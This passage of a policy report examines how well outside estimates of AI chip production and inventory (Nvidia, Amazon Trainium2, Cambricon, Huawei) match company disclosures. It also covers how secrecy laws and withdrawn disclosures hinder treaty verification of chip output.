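Nvidia's inventory is hard to convert from dollars to chips. *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements* lists $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, up from $10.1 billion a year earlier. Finished goods made up $8.8 billion of the 2026 total. The conversion should use the cost of making a chip, which Epoch AI estimates at $3,480 for an H200. At that cost, the reported 700,000 unsold H200s would account for $2.4 billion of the finished goods. Dividing the $8.8 billion by the $43,200 selling price of a B300 would instead give about 204,000 chips, less than a third of the reported number of unsold H200s.

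If the other $6.4 billion was all Blackwell chips, at the $6,400 that a B200 costs to make, Nvidia had about a million of them. But Epoch AI estimates that AI chips make up 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's total inventory. If AI chips made up 75 percent of finished goods, Nvidia had about 650,000 Blackwell chips. Nvidia doesn't publish the breakdown of finished goods needed to determine the actual number.

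The date of production is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished 45 percent of the unsold H200s, or 315,000 chips, in the third quarter of 2025. IFP gives sales of 127,000 H100s and H200s for that quarter. By these figures, an analyst who counted only sales would have missed most of that quarter's production of the two models.

#### Where the H200s went

Nvidia would have had 950,000 H200s, including the 250,000 made in early 2026, if it had sold none. The July filing accounts for only a small share of them. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 inventory and purchase commitments, which would cover at most 115,000 chips at Epoch AI's cost estimate. It also shipped some to China under license, but those sales brought in less than 1 percent of data-center revenue in the July quarter. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000, that is fewer than 33,000 chips.

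About 800,000 H200s remain unaccounted for. Nvidia may have sold them to other customers or still have them, or the reported stock figure may have been too high. IFP itself thought Nvidia's decision to restart production might mean the company had fewer than 950,000. Under a treaty, an inspector would have to count the chips in storage to choose between these explanations.

#### Written off but not destroyed

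Chipmakers sometimes write off chips that still exist. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips, all of which still existed. AMD wrote off $800 million of its own China-only chips in the same year, then reversed $360 million when it got export licenses and sold some of them. A production declaration should count a chip as lost only if someone has destroyed it, and a verifier should ask for evidence of the destruction.

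Inventory held by partners is harder to find. Google's balance sheet does not include finished TPUs that its suppliers haven't delivered, and Amazon's does not include its undelivered chips. Epoch AI estimates this inventory by projecting sales for early 2026. It bases the Google projection on Broadcom's revenue forecast and the Amazon projection on the 2025 growth rate. These projections would miss chips stockpiled for a later quarter.

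Even a difference in quarter length can create an apparent surplus. Nvidia's current quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so production at a steady weekly rate would appear to grow by almost 8 percent.

### What buyers spend

NVIDIA reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) divides this into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Hyperscalers publish their capital spending, which should be at least as large as their purchases.

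Hyperscalers' planned spending is more than enough to cover the revenue Nvidia reports from them. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* puts Microsoft's planned spending for fiscal 2026 at $190 billion, and Amazon has announced $200 billion for the year. At those rates, the two companies would spend $195 billion in six months. Nvidia's revenue from all hyperscalers in the six months to July was $91.8 billion, so it could have doubled without exceeding the planned spending of these two.

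The test is imprecise because capital spending also pays for land, buildings, power equipment, networks, ordinary servers and the companies' own chips. If Microsoft spent between 40 and 60 percent of its planned $190 billion on AI chips at $45,000 each, it would get between 1.7 million and 2.5 million chips. Higher component prices, which account for about $25 billion of the plan, add to the uncertainty. An analyst who mistook that sum for extra equipment would overestimate the quantity by 15 percent.

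The company that uses the chips may also not be the one that buys them. When an AI developer rents from a cloud provider, the developer records a rental cost and the provider records the purchase, so adding both would count the chips twice. Nvidia can also move customers between categories. In the July quarter, it moved one company from the AI cloud group to the hyperscalers because that company's business had changed, and revised the earlier figures to match.

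#### Large customers in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia also discloses how much of its revenue comes from each of its largest direct customers, without naming them. In the July quarter, one customer accounted for 16 percent, or about $15.4 billion. A verifier who knew the customer's name could look for the same amount in its purchasing records.

Direct customers are often server makers, and the chips end up with someone else. Over the half-year to July, three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Only one reached 10 percent in the second quarter of that period, so at least two of the three must have cut their purchases from more than $12 billion each in the first quarter to less than $10 billion each in the second. Meanwhile, Nvidia's total revenue grew by 18 percent, and its revenue from companies based in Taiwan more than doubled, from $12 billion to $27 billion.

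The most likely explanation is that more chips went through Taiwanese server makers. The chips may still have reached the same data centers, since Nvidia's *Segment Information* attributes 76 percent of data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 to buyers in the United States and Europe. A verifier who compared only Nvidia's direct sales with cloud companies' purchases could have wrongly concluded that chips were missing.

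Server counts could link buyers' accounts to suppliers', but only if it is clear what counts as a server. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) forecasts shipments of nearly 2.8 million AI servers in 2026. That would be about 22 million chips at eight per server, or 11 million at four. A 72-chip Nvidia rack holds 18 trays of four chips, so it could count as one server or as 18.

#### Nvidia as a buyer

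Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts the memory portion at $160 billion in August. That is more than four times the value of the HBM market in 2025, though the commitments cover several years and may include other kinds of memory.

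As of July, Nvidia expected $92 billion of its commitments to fall due by the end of January 2027. If suppliers' sales to Nvidia were far above or below that amount, a verifier could ask why. But Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements, and it does not say how many wafers or gigabytes they cover.

### How independent the checks are

Epoch AI compares its annual results with estimates from JPMorgan, TrendForce, SemiWiki and others, which it describes as independent. The results generally agree well with these estimates. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and JPMorgan estimated 52,000. For Nvidia in 2024, the figures are 187,000 and 192,000.

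However, some of the agreement is circular. SemiWiki is the main source of Epoch AI's capacity figures, and Epoch AI also cites SemiWiki's 13 percent share for Google as a match for its own estimate. That comparison can test the estimate for Google, but not the total capacity. If TSMC had 10 percent more capacity than SemiWiki reported, both shares would be wrong but still agree.

The HBM figures have a similar weakness because they depend on Counterpoint's market shares. Counterpoint also sells a study, *Global Cloud AI GPU, CPU and Compute ASIC Report, Q1 2026* (2026), which covers AI chips, packaging, HBM and cloud companies' investment. If an analyst compared the study's chip estimates with Epoch AI's estimates of memory supply, the two might match because both rely on Counterpoint's data.

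Errors can also cancel within the model. Epoch AI uses its assumed wafer prices twice, first to convert TSMC's revenue into wafers and then to estimate how much a chip costs to make. It divides the value of Nvidia's inventory by that cost to estimate the number of chips in it. If the assumed prices are too high, the model underestimates both the wafer supply and the number of chips in inventory. The share of wafers used by AI chips may then look about right even though both counts are too low.

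Disagreement between estimates is sometimes more useful than agreement. JPMorgan estimated that Broadcom used 96,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs used 81,000. JPMorgan's total may include chips that Broadcom made for other customers, such as Meta. If those chips explain the whole difference of 15,000 wafers, they also account for that many of the 84,000 wafers in Epoch AI's residual.

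The H20 write-off is a better test because one of its inputs came from Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI divided the $1.9 billion write-off by its own estimate of the manufacturing cost per chip and got about the same number of chips as press reports had given. The match supports the cost estimate, unless the press figure came from the same calculation.

A regulator could get more independent figures by asking each company for its own records. Since January 2026, companies that want to export H200s to China have had to certify that the exports will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests using the component model to test this condition. IFP recommends asking the exporter for its inventory, unfinished production, orders and delivery dates. It also recommends asking TSMC how full its packaging lines are, and the memory makers how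 much of their capacity they have committed. The Commerce Department can check the exporter's certification directly with these suppliers.

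## How accurate past estimates have been

A verifier could rely on outside estimates only if they are usually about right. The best check is to compare an analyst's count of past production with a number the company later disclosed, because a verifier would also be looking back at a period that had ended. Forecasts are harder to get right, because the forecaster has to predict demand and factory problems as well as count chips. Where nobody has disclosed a number, estimates can only be compared with each other. If they are far apart, at least one must be badly wrong, but close agreement doesn't prove that any of them is right.

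Chip companies rarely publish unit counts, so the record is short.

### Nvidia's seven million chips

In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding sales to China. The two figures are in different units because Huang counted each Blackwell chip's two dies separately. The small print on his slide reads "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip", so the 6 million Blackwell GPUs are 3 million chips in the usual sense.

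For the same period, Epoch AI's revenue model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper count was about 8 percent too high and the Blackwell count 15 percent too low. Together they came to 6.84 million, 2 percent below Huang's total of 7 million. An analyst who missed the small print would have thought that the model's Blackwell count was less than half the true number.

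The total was close largely because errors happened to offset each other, and they offset less when the chips are measured by computing power. If every Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, as a B300 does, the model's chip counts come to 10.7 million H100-equivalents and Huang's to 11.5 million, a difference of 7 percent.

Huang's figures are round numbers. If he rounded to the nearest million dies, Nvidia had shipped between 2.75 million and 3.25 million Blackwells, and the model's estimate was between 8 and 22 percent too low. Epoch AI thinks a chief executive would be more likely to round sales down than up, which would make the shortfall larger.

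Price probably explains part of the shortfall. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, its 2.54 million Blackwells would have brought in about $100 billion. For the same revenue to cover 3 million chips, the average price would have to be $33,400 instead of $39,400. But even the lowest prices in Epoch AI's ranges would give only 2.87 million. The model may also have assigned too much revenue to Hopper. Moving enough revenue to Blackwell to remove the 300,000 extra Hoppers would add about 220,000 Blackwells, roughly half the shortfall. Epoch AI is reluctant to do this because Nvidia's executives were fairly specific about how revenue divided between the two generations.

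The Hopper revenue figures are also hard to reconcile. Huang said that the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that the revenue was about $126 billion, which would mean about 5 million chips at that price. Some of the extra revenue could have come from servers sold with the chips, or from cheaper cards that Epoch AI doesn't count separately. A verifier could have the same problem with a declaration that listed both units and revenue.

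Huang spoke before the dataset came out, so these comparisons were not blind tests. Epoch AI later raised its Hopper prices to fit his total, which ensured a Hopper count near 4 million. It mentions no such adjustment to its Blackwell prices, so the 15 percent error is a better guide to how accurate the method would be without a known total to match.

Newer disclosures have been less helpful. In July 2026, Huang promised "giant amounts" of the next generation (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Google doesn't disclose its TPU volumes. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own AI chips, which would fit almost any estimate.

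### Amazon's Trainium2

Epoch AI did much worse with Trainium2, the chip that Amazon designs for its own data centers. In early January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of them. On February 5 Amazon announced that "1.4 million chips" had "landed", and in March Epoch AI adopted that figure. Its first estimate had been about 1.8 times as high.

Amazon's figure is slightly ambiguous because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, the company said "over 1.4 million" on its earnings call, and the number seems to be for early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI thinks these ambiguities could put the figure off by about 10 percent. Even if the true number was 10 percent higher, or 1.54 million, the first estimate was more than 60 percent too high.

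Amazon publishes no quarterly Trainium revenue, so Epoch AI had started from data centers. It used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate the number of chips at two large campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. It then had to guess how many Trainium2 chips were elsewhere. A later version of the calculation shows how much depends on that guess:

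all Trainium2 chips = chips at the two campuses ÷ campuses' share of Anthropic's chips ÷ Anthropic's share of all chips

The campuses had roughly 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed a range of 70 to 85 percent for the first share and 60 to 90 percent for the second, and got a central estimate of 1.9 million Trainium2 chips in total, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. That estimate implies that the two campuses held about 54 percent of all Trainium2 chips, while Amazon's total implies about 74 percent, if the campus counts were right. The interval includes the true number, but an interval that wide would be little use for checking a declaration.

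Morgan Stanley had come much closer a year earlier, when it forecast in February 2025 that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Amazon received 1.1 million in 2025, so the forecast appears to have been almost exactly right. The bank based it on how TSMC was allocating its CoWoS wafers. Every Trainium2 goes through CoWoS packaging, so the bank didn't need to know which data centers the chips would go to.

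Some luck was surely involved. Amazon has not said how many of the chips arrived in each year, so Epoch AI's split by year depends on a SemiAnalysis chart of relative production. Epoch AI also cited the forecast after Amazon's announcement, when it was already possible to see which forecasts had been accurate. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 180,000 Trainium3 chips for 2025 has not been checked, because Amazon gave no number for that model.

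### A company that reports its units

Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer listed in Shanghai, publishes the kind of figure a production declaration would contain. According to Epoch AI, Cambricon's annual report says the company made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. The report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), also states that Cambricon does no manufacturing itself, so the units it "made" are chips a foundry produced for it.

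Even this count needs some interpretation, because it covers every product Cambricon sells, including small chips for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI estimates that 7,204 of the units sold were these small chips, which leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip. This assumes that the small chips sold for about 471 yuan each, a price based on an equally indirect estimate for 2024. If that price is wrong, the number of AI chips sold could be up to 7 percent higher.

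Goldman Sachs's estimates for Cambricon were moderately too high. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* gives Goldman's estimate of 2025 production as 142,000 chips, 11 percent above the number Cambricon reported. Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Forced To Chase After China's NVIDIA Cambricon* gives a Goldman forecast of 145,000 shipments, 23 percent above actual sales of all products and 32 percent above Epoch AI's count of AI chips. The 142,000 estimate appeared when the year was nearly over, so most of the chips had already been made.

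JPMorgan expected Cambricon to get only 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. That is about a fifth of what Cambricon reported making. The bank counted only SMIC's chips, and counted them at the wafer stage, so stored dies or a second supplier could explain part of the gap. A simpler explanation is that JPMorgan expected production to stay near its 2024 level, which Cambricon's report implies was about 25,000 units, when in fact it grew fivefold.

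Cambricon is also a fairer test of the revenue method than Nvidia. Its revenue from data-center products in 2025 was 6.48 billion yuan, and press reports that September put the price of a Siyuan 590 at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. An analyst with only those numbers would have estimated between 81,000 and 108,000 chips. The midpoint price of 70,000 yuan gives about 93,000 chips, 16 percent below Epoch AI's count of 110,232. The average price from 2024, when one large customer seems to have got a steep discount, would have given 139,000, or 26 percent above that count.

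The 16 percent shortfall is close to the one for Blackwell, and the cause may be the same. Press reports tend to quote the price an ordinary buyer pays, while the largest customers negotiate discounts. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a verifier should worry about underestimates. If an estimate is 15 percent below true production, a state could leave 15 percent of its chips out of a declaration and still match the estimate.

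IDC put Cambricon's 2025 shipments at 116,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is within about 1 percent of the company's sales, but IDC's figure came out after Cambricon's annual report, so the match is weak evidence of IDC's skill.

### Forecasts of racks and packaging

Early in 2025, analysts cut their forecast for that year's shipments of Nvidia's GB200 racks from 50,000–80,000 to 25,000–35,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*). Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips.

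Nvidia has not published how many GB200 racks it shipped. The three million Blackwells Huang disclosed would fill at most 41,700 racks, but many were B300s, which go into a different rack. In Epoch AI's model, the B200 total through October is 1.6 million. Scaled up to match Huang's total, that becomes 1.9 million, enough for about 26,000 GB200 racks. Two more months at the October quarter's pace would bring the total to around 30,000. The real number must be lower, because some B200s went into ordinary servers and some shipped in 2024. The revised forecast was therefore about right or slightly high, and even the bottom of the original range was at least two-thirds too high.

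CoWoS forecasts are harder to score because they can only be checked against other outside estimates, made later and with better information. For the end of 2024, the market had expected 35,000 wafers per month and MoneyDJ more than 40,000. The usual estimate at the time was 35,000 to 40,000, so both were close.

Toolmakers later put capacity at the end of 2025 at 70,000. An industry forecast from August 2024 was 60,000, the *Commercial Times* gave 70,000 that December, and MoneyDJ gave 80,000. All three were within about 14 percent of the toolmakers' figure.

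Forecasts made further ahead have been less accurate. If capacity reaches about 130,000 by the end of 2026, a few weeks from now, the August 2024 forecast of 70,000 to 80,000 will have been 38 to 46 percent too low, and DIGITIMES's mid-2025 forecast of 88,000 about a third too low. The most accurate early forecast would be the 140,000 to 150,000 that unnamed suppliers gave in late 2024, which looked extreme at the time.

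Manufacturers' own forecasts can also be inaccurate. In late 2024, Intel told investors to expect sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 AI chips in 2025. By mid-2025, it had written off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory. Epoch AI found no later revenue figure for the chips and doubts that Intel met its forecast. An analyst who treated the forecast as production would probably have counted many chips that were never made.

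### Huawei

Huawei does not publish the number of Ascend chips it makes. These are some of the competing estimates for 2025, when its main models were the 910B, with one die, and the 910C, with two:

| Forecaster | Estimate for 2025 | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | Finished chips, perhaps only those made entirely in China |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 | 910Cs only |
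| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | Finished chips |
| JPMorgan | 600,000–650,000 | Dies made in China |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, including those with TSMC dies |
| IDC | 812,000 | Cards shipped in China |

Much of the fourfold difference between the highest and lowest figures comes from what each forecaster counted. The dies in JPMorgan's estimate would be enough for 600,000 or more 910Bs but only about half as many 910Cs, so the estimate is compatible with Bloomberg's. The 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues counted would contain about 1.46 million dies.

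Where the dies came from matters even more. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had 2.9 million TSMC dies. By their figures, its entire output for 2024 and 2025 would have needed about 2 million dies, or 2.7 million if a quarter were lost in packaging. Huawei could therefore have finished 805,000 chips in 2025 with few or no Chinese dies. In that case the American officials and SemiAnalysis could both be right, although Patel and colleagues call the officials' figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

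McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The SemiAnalysis article, by Patel and colleagues, gives a similar figure, 250,000 to 300,000, but as a forecast of how many 910Cs Huawei could make in 2026 using only Chinese memory. McGuire also describes 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier.

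Some estimates differ even when they measure the same thing. Bloomberg put the number of finished 910Cs at 300,000, while SemiAnalysis put it at 653,000. Bernstein's total chip count is only 13 percent below SemiAnalysis's, but it includes many fewer 910Cs, and by Epoch AI's ratings its chips have about 30 percent less computing power. Estimates of Chinese die production also differ widely. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis estimated up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, more than twice JPMorgan's estimate.

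Revenue offers a rough check. Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. The average price would be $37,500 if Huawei sold 200,000 chips, about the price of Nvidia's far more powerful B200, and $9,300 if it sold 805,000, slightly more than Cambricon's average price. So 200,000 looks too low as a count of everything Huawei sold. A total of 400,000, at nearly $19,000 each, is still possible, especially if some of the revenue came from complete servers.

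IDC may be using a broad definition, which would weaken the support its figure of 812,000 gives SemiAnalysis. It also counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Nvidia's legal sales of H20s in China mostly stopped in April, after a quarter in which it sold roughly 400,000, so most of the 2.2 million must have been cheaper cards or chips that arrived by other routes. DIGITIMES seems to define the market more narrowly. Its *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese firms will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million for all Chinese firms, and its counts for Huawei and Cambricon alone add up to more than 900,000.

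#### How the outlook for 2026 changed

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026. They expected its stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025 and Chinese factories to make enough HBM for at most 300,000 910Cs. A later Epoch AI report instead estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from an estimated 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei also expects to ship 1.5 million.

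The two forecasts hardly differ on Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI thinks will be enough for about 240,000 chips. Most of the increase comes from 750,000 units of a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Epoch AI also thinks that leftover and smuggled foreign memory will be enough for another 430,000 910Cs.

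The number of dies is misleading for a similar reason. Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips. But the dies in the 950 series measure about 400 mm², compared with roughly 665 mm² in the 910C, so the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about as much silicon as 1.3 million 910C dies. Bloomberg's sources may have been right about how much silicon Huawei would have and still underestimated the number of chips.

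An upper limit calculated from memory or wafer supply can therefore be too low if the manufacturer redesigns its chip. A verifier who relied on the 2025 forecast would have expected HBM supply to limit Huawei to a few hundred thousand chips in 2026.

The exact number matters less for the debate over export controls. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) put China's AI chip output in 2025 at 1 to 4 percent of American production, and its argument holds at either end of that range. A treaty would need much more precise estimates. The lowest estimate and SemiAnalysis's differ by 605,000 chips, which have about as much computing power as 400,000 H100s.

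### What the better estimates had in common

The table below gives the error as a share of the comparison figure. Plus signs mean that the estimate was too high.

| Quantity | Estimate | Comparison figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Past production, checked against disclosures** | | | |
| Nvidia Hopper, through October 2025 | 4.3 million (Epoch AI) | 4 million | +8% |
| Nvidia Blackwell, through October 2025 | 2.54 million (Epoch AI) | 3 million | −15% |
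| Both generations | 6.84 million (Epoch AI) | 7 million | −2% |
| Amazon Trainium2, total | 2.5 million (Epoch AI, first version) | 1.4 million | +79% |
| **Forecasts, checked against outcomes** | | | |
| Trainium2 made in 2025 | 1.1 million (Morgan Stanley) | About 1.1 million, inferred | About 0 |
| Cambricon units made in 2025 | 142,000 (Goldman Sachs) | 127,673 | +11% |
| Cambricon units sold in 2025 | 145,000 (Goldman Sachs) | 117,436 | +23% |
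| Cambricon units made in 2025 | 25,000–30,000 (JPMorgan) | 127,673 | −80% to −77% |
| GB200 racks in 2025, original forecast | 50,000–80,000 | At most 30,000, inferred | At least +67% |
| GB200 racks in 2025, revised forecast | 25,000–35,000 | At most 30,000, inferred | About right or high |
| CoWoS wafers per month, end of 2024 | 35,000 and 40,000 | 35,000–40,000, estimated | Within about 14% |
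| CoWoS wafers per month, end of 2025 | 60,000–80,000 | 70,000, from toolmakers | −14% to +14% |
| **Rival estimates with no known answer** | | | |
| Huawei AI chips in 2025 | 200,000–812,000 | Unknown | Fourfold spread |
| Amazon's older AI chips in 2024 | 200,000–1 million | Unknown | Fivefold spread |

The last row compares the production implied by a SemiAnalysis chart with an estimate by Omdia, another research firm. Epoch AI doesn't try very hard to resolve the difference, because the older chips are weak and add little to Amazon's total computing power.

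Most of the estimates that came within 15 percent started from a source that covered all of the chips. Nvidia's accounts include the revenue from every chip it sells, and TSMC's packaging plans include every Trainium2. By contrast, Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate started from two campuses and a guess about the rest. The method mattered more than the forecaster's reputation, since Epoch AI produced one of the best and one of the worst results in the table.

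Estimates were also more accurate when the product was already selling in large numbers. Nvidia had been selling Hopper chips for three years by the time of Huang's disclosure, and analysts had several independent reports of their price. JPMorgan's Cambricon forecast and the first rack forecasts were for products whose output was about to change quickly. Estimating output afterwards avoids some of that difficulty, but only if the company has published enough information in the meantime.

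Epoch AI had a good idea of which of its estimates to trust. It said it was most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Trainium, and later disclosures matched that order. It also called the large Trainium campuses a "robust floor" on the total, which they were. But its usual interval, a factor of 1.5 in either direction, would have been too narrow for the first Trainium2 estimate of 2.5 million. The lower end would have been about 1.7 million, which was still too high.

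The companies that disclosed these numbers had good news for investors. Huang wanted to show how quickly Blackwell was selling, and Amazon announced its 1.4 million chips and said customers had reserved them all. Such a company may be tempted to exaggerate, though it risks a lawsuit if it does. A state hiding chips from a treaty inspector would instead want its output to look small, and it could withhold the revenue figures and supplier records that made the better estimates possible.

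None of the companies in the table was trying to deceive a treaty inspector. Huawei comes closest, because it had a reason to hide where its dies came from. Outside estimates of how many chips it made still differ by a factor of four.

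## Secrecy laws and withdrawn disclosures

SMIC used to publish figures that could have narrowed the range of estimates for Huawei, but it phased them out between 2020 and 2022. Other companies and governments have since withdrawn data that a verifier would want, and several countries have tightened their laws against sharing information about chipmaking.

### What has disappeared from company accounts

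SMIC used to report its revenue from FinFET chips, which it makes at 14 nm and below. It stopped in the second quarter of 2020, according to DIGITIMES. Shilov writes in *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node* that SMIC combined FinFET revenue with revenue from its older 28 nm node, apparently because it was selling so few 14 nm chips.

The merged category was still useful. SMIC (2022) put it at 18.6 percent of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2021, up from 5.0 percent a year earlier. In dollars, it grew from about $44 million to $263 million. In its next quarterly results, SMIC replaced the breakdown by node with one by wafer size. The smallest category that includes FinFET is now 12-inch wafers, which brought in about $912 million in the last quarter of 2021.

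Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said the new breakdown suited a company whose factories each run several nodes, according to Alpha Spread's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2022). But TSMC also moves work between nodes and still reports revenue for each. American export controls are a more likely motive, since they targeted SMIC's most advanced chips.

SMIC has also become quieter about its capacity. In its report on 2020, it said it had installed FinFET capacity for 15,000 wafers. By May 2023 its executives would say little about either 7 nm or 14 nm, according to *SMIC and the vanishing 14nm* (Liang, 2023). SMIC kept reporting its total capacity across all nodes, but CSIS's figure of 20,000 7 nm wafers per month would have been only about 7 percent of the total for early 2022. Doubling 7 nm production by converting other lines might not have changed the total.

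ASML, the lithography company, stopped publishing its quarterly orders this year. Reuters' *ASML to stop publishing most-closely watched metric* (2025) reported the decision a year in advance. ASML called the figure too "lumpy" and blamed it for swings in the share price. Orders take roughly six to 18 months to fill, according to Sterling, so the figure gave early notice of new factory capacity. The last figure from ASML (2026) was €13.2 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025. The Standard's *ASML posts record orders on AI chip demand* reported that analysts had expected €6.32 billion, so anyone relying on their estimate instead of the published figure would have missed more than half of the orders.

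van Gerven (2025), in *ASML cautions against euphoria after solid quarter*, reports that ASML would still publish its backlog of unfilled orders. A verifier can use it to estimate new orders:

new orders ≈ sales + growth in backlog

This gives the total orders between two backlog figures but not when each order came in. ASML still reports the machines it sells, so a verifier has lost some warning time but can still count them.

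Reuters reported in January 2025 that since September 2023 the Dutch government had left most of ASML's sales to China out of its public data on dual-use exports (goods with civilian and military uses). The official total for 2023 was €253 million, which made China the sixth-largest destination, but it would have been first with ASML's sales included. The foreign ministry said it withheld the figures because readers could easily trace them to specific companies. The missing data are hard to replace. ASML publishes its total sales to China, more than $7 billion in 2024, but not which machines it sold there, and the type of machine determines how advanced a chip the buyer can make. China's import statistics fill part of this gap, but only while China continues to publish them.

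Some companies stop mentioning a product, as Intel apparently did with its Gaudi 3 sales. Paywalls are a smaller problem because a treaty body could subscribe to sources such as DIGITIMES, which limits most of Liang's article to subscribers.

### China's data and espionage laws

China's Data Security Law took effect on September 1, 2021. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), it covers any record of information, electronic or not. The strictest controls apply to "core national data", which includes data related to national security and the "lifelines" of the economy. Ministries and regions draw up catalogs of "important data" for their industries, and the law restricts sending such data abroad. The law does not say whether a factory's wafer count belongs in either class, which gives a cautious chipmaker a reason not to publish the count.

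Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars anyone in China, including employees, analysts and journalists, from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. Under Article 2, people outside China can also be liable if their handling of data harms China's national security. But Article 36 also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, so a chip agreement could create a legal way to share the data.

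The 2014 Counter-Espionage Law covered "state secrets or intelligence". The 2023 revision added other documents and data "related to national security interests" without defining them, according to Faegre Drinker's *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law, Increasing Risks for Multinationals Operating in China*. A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law* points out that courts could already punish someone for passing on an unmarked document that they should have known concerned national security, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Either way, an analyst who asks a factory engineer about monthly output cannot be sure the question is legal.

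Foreign researchers lost access to several Chinese databases in 2022 and 2023. *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (Zhu and Xie, 2023) reports that Wind, China's largest financial data firm, began cutting off some data in September 2022, when new rules on data exports took effect. The blocked records included companies' shareholders and ultimate owners. *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (The China Project, 2023) says that Qichacha, a corporate registry service, began asking for a Chinese phone number in April 2023. C4ADS, which later traced smuggled Nvidia chips, had used Qichacha in a report on China's defense trade with Russia. A verifier would need the same ownership records to recognize a front company ordering chips for someone else.

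More than ten overseas users told Bloomberg (2023) that they could still get Wind's other data despite the restrictions. Wei reports in *China builds 'black box' around economy* that procurement documents and statistical yearbooks also became harder to reach. Schneider and Zhang (2023) relay Wei's finding that research by American think tanks, including work on the Chinese military's chip purchases, helped prompt the campaign. If so, a verifier who publishes good work based on an open source may lose access to it.

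TechInsights found the TSMC die in Huawei's accelerator. On October 9, 2025, China put the company on its unreliable entity list, which bans it from trade and investment in the country, according to the South China Morning Post. The order also forbids people in China from cooperating with TechInsights, especially by "transmitting data or providing sensitive information", according to a translation quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*. Global Trade Alert (2025) lists the ban as in force with no end date and covering nine subsidiaries. TechInsights can still take apart chips it obtains elsewhere, but a Chinese reseller who supplied one would be breaking the order.

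### South Korea and Taiwan

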